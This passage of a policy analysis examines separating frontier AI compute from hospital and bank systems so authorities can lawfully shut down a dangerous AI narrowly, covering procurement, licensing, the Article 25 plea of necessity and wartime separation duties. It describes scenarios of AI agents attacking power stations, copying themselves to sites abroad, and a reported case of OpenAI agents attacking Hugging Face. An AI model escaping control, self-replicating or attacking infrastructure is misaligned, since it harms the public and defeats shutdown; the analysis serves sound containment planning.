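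The problem is more serious for small countries that have only one or two large data centers and whose laws keep health records in the country. AWS plans to extend its sovereign cloud to Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal through Local Zones. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* describes these as a way to store data in a particular place or run applications that cannot tolerate delay. A similar outpost could hold a country's hospital records well away from its AI campus. Portugal may soon need one, since Epoch AI expects the AI site at Sines to have about 15 times as much computing power in late 2027 as it had in April 2026. If a country has only one suitable site, a separate hall with its own power feed and cooling is probably the best it can do.

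Separating AI from other tenants is harder in colocation buildings, where landlords rent to whoever needs space. Only about 1% of data center capacity is available, according to the American Security Project, so a hospital that discovers that frontier AI is running in the next hall may have nowhere to move. Long leases also slow separation. Microsoft's can run for up to 20 years, so a rule that exempted existing contracts might not apply to some buildings until the 2040s. If one AI company leases a whole site, however, the lease already excludes other tenants.

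Existing data centers also change their use. Meta's Prometheus site opened as a conventional data center in 2017 and turned to frontier AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Its power was due to rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. If a landlord converted part of a shared site, a hospital's servers could end up beside frontier AI without being moved. A separation rule for new buildings would miss such conversions unless it also applied when an operator requested much more power for an existing site.

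New buildings are still the best place to start, because there will be so many of them. In October 2025, Microsoft expected to roughly double its total data center footprint within two years. If it does, about half of its footprint in late 2027 will be new.

A country that required separation might lose investment to one that did not. IFP describes Gulf states courting AI companies with cheap power and money from sovereign wealth funds. A company would be unlikely to move a training campus abroad to save 2%, especially if it already planned to build a separate site. The risk is greater for inference pools, because a company could serve the same customers from a country that let it use every accelerator. A government could prevent this by regulating the customers. For example, if hospitals could buy only AI services with a protected pool, the supplier would need one wherever it kept its machines.

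### What could make companies separate more

Public procurement is the quickest way to introduce separation, because a government can require it in its own contracts without a new law. The US government already does this for redundancy through FedRAMP, which requires cloud providers to have enough spare data center capacity for the most important federal systems. But according to the American Security Project, private companies own between 70% and 77% of US critical infrastructure operators, and FedRAMP does not bind them. Most American hospitals and banks would benefit only if providers chose to sell them the same service.

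Conditions on grid connections would apply to private companies and could give them faster access to power, which they badly want. An estimated 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and power was the main constraint. An owner might gladly pay for separate feeds to get connected a year sooner. IFP's special compute zones rely on a similar bargain. However, such conditions would mostly affect new campuses, many of which will hold only AI anyway. They would matter more for mixed campuses and for conversions like the one at Prometheus. They could do little for users who need a protected serving pool, because a connection permit covers only a building's electricity.

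Insurers could charge a hospital less for business interruption cover if its host had a separate power feed. They would first need to estimate how often authorities will shut down AI sites, and they have almost no past cases to work from. A policy might also exclude losses caused by a government order. Insurance is more likely to encourage protection against fires and power cuts, and that protection would often help in an AI shutdown too.

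Licensing is the strongest way to require separation, but also the slowest. A regulator could make separation a condition for operating a large AI site or for hosting a critical service. The second approach would usually cost less, because a hospital's servers use little power and are much easier to move than an AI campus. Health and banking regulators also already know which services are critical, while an AI regulator would have to find out. However, hospitals would have to pay for the change, and some would need public money.

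Licensing could also address competitive pressure. According to IFP, each AI company spends too little on security because it fears falling behind the others. The same fear discourages companies from leaving accelerators idle for hospitals, but a company might accept a licensing rule that required its competitors to do the same.

### How far the market will go

Keeping hospitals' and banks' computer systems out of new AI training campuses is cheap, and most companies will probably do it without being required to. A law could require it at little cost, and would guard against the occasional landlord who houses these systems alongside AI training to fill an empty hall.

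Separate power, cooling and control planes for critical hosting cost more, but sovereign cloud providers cover the cost of even stricter separation with a premium of 10–15%. Customers with a legal duty will buy it, and others may buy some of it as protection against ordinary outages. Moving existing tenants out of mixed buildings costs much more, because they have leases to break and few empty halls to move into. They will probably move only as their contracts end, unless a government pays.

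Protected inference pools are the form of separation that providers are least likely to adopt voluntarily. They would add only a few percent to a provider's total costs, but they would tie up machines the provider could otherwise rent out immediately, and a customer such as a hospital cannot easily check that the pool is separate. Splitting a whole fleet into many small pools would be so wasteful that even a regulator should hesitate to require it, but a regulator could reasonably ask for one protected pool for critical users and leave the rest of the fleet undivided.

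## Whether separation would make narrow emergency action lawful

Few companies will set aside a protected pool for hospitals unless someone requires it, and a government might do so for legal reasons. The argument is that an authority could lawfully stop a dangerous AI system at a separate site when the same action at a mixed site would do too much harm. It depends on six premises:

1. The law limits the harm that an emergency measure may do to others.
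2. The harm a shutdown does depends on what shares the shutdown unit.
3. Separation reduces that harm.
4. The authority can identify the right unit in time.
5. The AI system stays in that unit.
6. The authority has a legal ground to act at all.

The premises about harm hold up well. Finding the system and containing it depend on the emergency, and separation cannot supply a legal ground.

### The plea of necessity

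Many countries require their officials to act proportionately in an emergency. When the harm crosses a border, the main test is Article 25 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has accepted the conditions in Article 25 as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

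Article 25 covers a state that breaks an obligation to another state and pleads that an emergency left it no choice. The plea succeeds only if four conditions hold:

- The act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril".
- The act did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed, or of the international community as a whole.
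- The obligation itself does not rule out the plea.
- The state did not contribute substantially to the emergency.

This is stricter than the ordinary necessity test, which requires only the least harmful measure that works. The acting state is also not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

The plea of necessity suits AI emergencies because it does not require any government to have done wrong, and an escaped AI system may not be acting on anyone's behalf. The other grounds that *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2017) discusses are self-defense, which requires an armed attack, and countermeasures, which respond to another state's wrongful act. Germany holds that a state may sometimes use active counter-operations against a malicious cyber operation even when neither ground is available (position reproduced in *Plea of necessity* by CCDCOE,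 a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center). *The plea of necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) calls the plea an "oft overlooked" response.

Article 25 also protects countries outside the dispute. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* gives the example of a state that responds to a cyberattack by shutting down foreign infrastructure that a whole region relies on for communications. Even if the shutdown is lawful toward one country, it may breach obligations to the others, and the state would need a separate justification for harming them.

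A domestic shutdown can raise similar questions. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 24*, a government shuts down its own internet to curb protests, which disconnects a neighboring country that relied on a network there. *Scenario 24* considers whether the government violated the neighbor's sovereignty, human rights law, telecommunications law or its responsibility to prevent harm across borders. A government that closed an AI campus on its own soil could face similar complaints if foreign hospitals kept their records there.

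### What separation changes under Article 25

Suppose the 200 MW campus is in one country and agents running in building A are disabling power stations in a neighboring country. People will die if this continues, and the host government does not respond. The neighbor's cyber agency has found a way to operate the campus's power switches remotely. Building B holds the records of most hospitals in the host country, and those records have no failover.

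| Switches available | Cutting the whole campus | Cutting building A alone |
|---|---|---|
| One for the campus | May be the only way, but seriously impairs the host's health service | Impossible |
| One for each building | Does more than the emergency requires, so the plea fails | May be the only way, and the hospitals keep their records |

If one switch controls the whole campus, the neighbor might have no lawful way to stop the agents. Separate switches might give it one, provided that building B does not depend on building A for cooling, network access or its control plane. Lawfulness also depends on how much harm the shutdown would cause. If building B held only one small clinic's records, a tribunal might not regard them as an essential interest of the host country, and the neighbor could perhaps defend shutting down the whole campus if it had no narrower option.

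Separation also restricts the neighbor. If the neighbor can stop the agents by cutting off only building A, it can no longer justify cutting off the whole campus. This holds even if the narrower action takes an hour longer, unless the power stations would fail within that hour.

The plea also fails if the neighbor had a lawful alternative, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Cooperation with other countries counts as an alternative. If the host government would open building A's breakers on request, the neighbor has to ask rather than break into the controls itself. Separate switches and a telephone line that someone answers at night therefore give the host country some legal protection against foreign interference, so it has a reason to install them even if it doubts it will ever need them.

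The International Court of Justice applied these conditions strictly in 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had suspended and then abandoned its part of a joint project, citing environmental dangers. The court accepted that necessity can excuse a breach but rejected Hungary's plea. It was not convinced that stopping work was the only way to deal with the problems, and it found that Hungary had helped cause the situation.

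A government that neglects to prepare for AI emergencies might face the same objection. Suppose it let an AI company move into a building that hosted foreign hospitals' records, ignored warnings that one switch shut down the whole building, and later had to use that switch. The foreign countries could argue that it had contributed to the emergency. The government would reply that the AI, not the wiring, caused the danger. No court appears to have decided such a case, but the risk of losing the plea is another reason to separate AI systems from other services in advance.

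Separation helps less when the AI itself is an essential interest. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to develop, deploy and control AI, including the computing infrastructure, without foreign dependence or manipulation. A country that runs its tax office or air defenses on the model in building A could argue that cutting off that building seriously impairs an essential interest, even if every hospital stays online. The neighbor would have a better case if it could stop only the serving pool that the agents used.

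### Finding the system and keeping it in one place

An authority that cuts off the wrong building does harm without removing the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. A foreign government without access to OpenAI's records would probably have found the attack harder to trace.

Under Article 25, a state must show that the peril was real and not merely possible, but it can rely on the evidence reasonably available at the time. This helps a government that is unsure how much damage the agents will do, but it helps less if the government does not know where they are, because it must also show that its action was the only way to stop them.

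Physical separation reduces the harm from uncertainty about where the agents are running. Suppose investigators know the agents are in one of four AI halls but cannot tell which. If the halls contain nothing but AI, the authority can cut off all four, and three groups of AI customers lose service unnecessarily. If each hall also holds hospital records, the authority must either cut off all those hospitals or keep looking while the attack continues. Finer switches would not help much here, because the authority does not know which one to use.

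The system must also stay where the authority found it. If the agents have copied themselves to sites in five countries, the neighbor needs a justification for acting in each one. Four of the sites might hold only AI, while the fifth also holds a national payment system. If the neighbor cannot lawfully cut off the fifth site, and the copies there can continue the attack alone, then cutting off the other four no longer protects it and is harder to justify. The legal benefit of separating one country's data centers can therefore depend on whether other countries have separated theirs.

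### The missing power to act

Proportionality limits how a government may use a power it already has, but does not create that power. A building inspector who enters a house without authority is trespassing however little she does there, and an official who cuts off one rack without authority has a similar problem. At home, a legislature has to provide the power, as the bills in Washington and London would. On another country's territory, a government needs that country's consent or another ground in international law.

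A government that sent technicians abroad to open a breaker without consent would plainly violate the host country's sovereignty, however few machines lost power. The law is less settled when the government acts remotely because, according to Kurosaki, states disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that forbids cyber intrusions. A state that accepts the rule gains protection from foreign intrusions but has less freedom to conduct its own operations abroad. Under such a rule, a remote command that stops one AI account and damages nothing could be unlawful even if only the target noticed it. Without the rule, the command might not breach any obligation, in which case the government would not need to plead necessity.

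Necessity is also a weaker basis for action than a legal power to act. It excuses a breach after the fact, and only for as long as the emergency lasts. Once its power stations are safe, the neighbor must again meet its obligations to the host country and stop interfering with building A. It may also have to pay for losses. The Commission left open when compensation is due, but Hungary accepted in the Danube case that it would still have to compensate its partner even if necessity applied. A successful plea between governments also might not protect the individual operators from prosecution under the host country's computer crime laws.

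Separate rules govern when a state may use armed force, so the neighbor could not rely on the Article 25 plea to bomb building A, even if nothing else stood near it. Being able to strike precisely, as the law of war requires, does not create a right to attack either. The International Committee of the Red Cross told states in *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) that nothing in the law of war authorizes force contrary to the UN Charter.

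A government can avoid entering foreign territory by giving orders to its own companies. Many data centers belong to companies based in another country, whose government may be able to order them to stop a system abroad. The June order to Anthropic worked this way, and the American company withdrew its models from users everywhere. Such an order is probably the quickest way to get a narrow stop across borders when the company cooperates. But it does not reach foreign companies, and the host country may object to another government controlling machines on its soil.

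An agreement made in advance would be a firmer basis for emergency action, and states have made one for oil pollution at sea. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. Britain tried other remedies and then bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, but no country protested. In 1969 states agreed a convention that lets a coastal state act on the high seas against serious oil pollution from a shipping accident, but requires the action to be proportionate to the damage.

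An AI agreement would be harder to reach because a data center is inside a country's territory, and the tanker was not. But each host country could agree to stop particular units itself on a justified request, or to let another state do so if it failed to respond within a set time. Separation cannot itself provide the legal ground for a shutdown, but it would make this consent easier to give. It would be reckless for a government to promise to shut down a building within 20 minutes if that building held its hospitals' records, but it could make that promise if the records were kept elsewhere.

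### The wartime duty to separate

The law of war already requires states to think about separation before an attack. Under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, the defending side must, "to the maximum extent feasible", try to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other precautions against the dangers of military operations.

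*Taking care* (McKenzie and Massingham) treats this as an obligation that designers of digital infrastructure must consider. A state cannot move a data center out of a city when war begins, as it could a truck. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) therefore warns that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war.

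The words "to the maximum extent feasible" make the duty depend on circumstances. A similar rule for frontier AI could require separate buildings on a new campus, but only separate halls in a small country with one suitable site. But a host can always claim under such wording that separation was too expensive, so a regulator would need to say what it expects at each type of site.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been applying these ideas to digital systems. In *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, Zhou (2026), an ICRC legal adviser, discusses cloud services and data centers that serve both civilians and armed forces. (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war, and ICT is information and communication technology.) Zhou writes that reducing the risk depends partly on peacetime preparation, including separating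 components used for military purposes from those that serve only civilians.

ICRC's working paper *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (July 2026) asks states to separate military and civilian infrastructure, services and products "physically or technically" where feasible. These two options correspond closely to physical and logical separation. According to the paper, if part of a company's infrastructure becomes a military objective, an attacker must consider all reasonably foreseeable harm, including indirect harm to people who rely on the infrastructure for essential services, and must not attack if that harm would be excessive. An authority planning an AI shutdown would do well to count the same indirect effects, such as ambulance crews being unable to connect to a dispatch system.

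The request for separation is a recommendation to states, not a new rule. Zhou reports that on 1 April Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published a first draft of wider guidance on digital operations in war. On 3 November, the ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) announced guidance on respecting the law of war, ahead of a conference in Jordan in December.

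In peacetime, Article 58 is only an analogy. It binds the parties to an armed conflict, although they have to prepare to comply before the conflict starts, and it concerns military objectives. A commercial model that breaks into company networks is not a military objective just because it is dangerous. Article 58 also anticipates an enemy attack that may destroy the hospital, while an emergency shutdown comes from an authority that can turn the power back on. Cloud companies therefore have no duty under Article 58 to keep ordinary commercial AI away from hospital records. A legislature that wants such a duty has to create it, and could borrow Article 58's wording.

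### Overuse, targeting and shielding

A switch that harms few bystanders may tempt officials to overuse it. It may also work better for pressuring another country, because a government could cut off one foreign ministry or bank without hurting its own companies. In June, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said that one aim of its technology package was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, as Chavez (2026) reports in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*.

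Proportionality alone gives weak protection against this, since even a minor danger can justify a stop that does very little harm. The law therefore needs a minimum level of danger that does not fall as switches become more precise. Article 25 requires a grave and imminent peril even if the stop would affect only one customer. A domestic law could add an expiry date for each order and a duty to publish its reasons. Chavez argues that Washington cannot promise its allies never to cut off their access to American AI, but can set clear rules for doing so and eventually put them into law. Such rules would make abuse easier to recognize, though they would not stop a government determined to break them.

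A site containing only frontier AI may also be easier for an enemy to identify and attack. Separation removes some of the legal restraint on an attacker, because fewer civilians would suffer if the site were a lawful target. But mixed sites are not safe either, as the Gulf strikes showed. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that armed forces increasingly rely on commercial clouds that also support civilian services. If an enemy is going to attack the AI anyway, hospitals are safer with their computing hosted elsewhere.

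Military and civilian AI may still share a site even if both are kept away from hospitals. If an army uses one serving pool on a campus, an enemy may regard the whole building as a target, including the pools that serve schools and shops. According to a legal analysis in Just Security of the Gulf strikes, applying the rules to data centers raises difficult questions. A country that expects war therefore has reason to put military AI on a separate site too.

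A company might also mix services deliberately. It could host hospital records to make closing its AI hall look disproportionate, just as it could host them to keep its power during a shortage. The law of war forbids using civilians to shield a military objective, but an attacker must still take account of the civilians when the other side breaks that rule. An authority facing an AI emergency should likewise take account of the patients, because they did not choose where the hospital keeps its records. The tactic could therefore keep the hall open when the danger is moderate, though probably not if the AI were about to cause mass deaths.

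A regulator has to act before the emergency. It could forbid new critical services from moving into AI halls and fine hosts that accept them. It could also require each hospital to keep a working copy of its records at another site and practice switching to it. If the hospital can switch in ten minutes, closing the AI hall does its patients little harm, and having the hospital as a tenant gives the company almost no protection against a shutdown.
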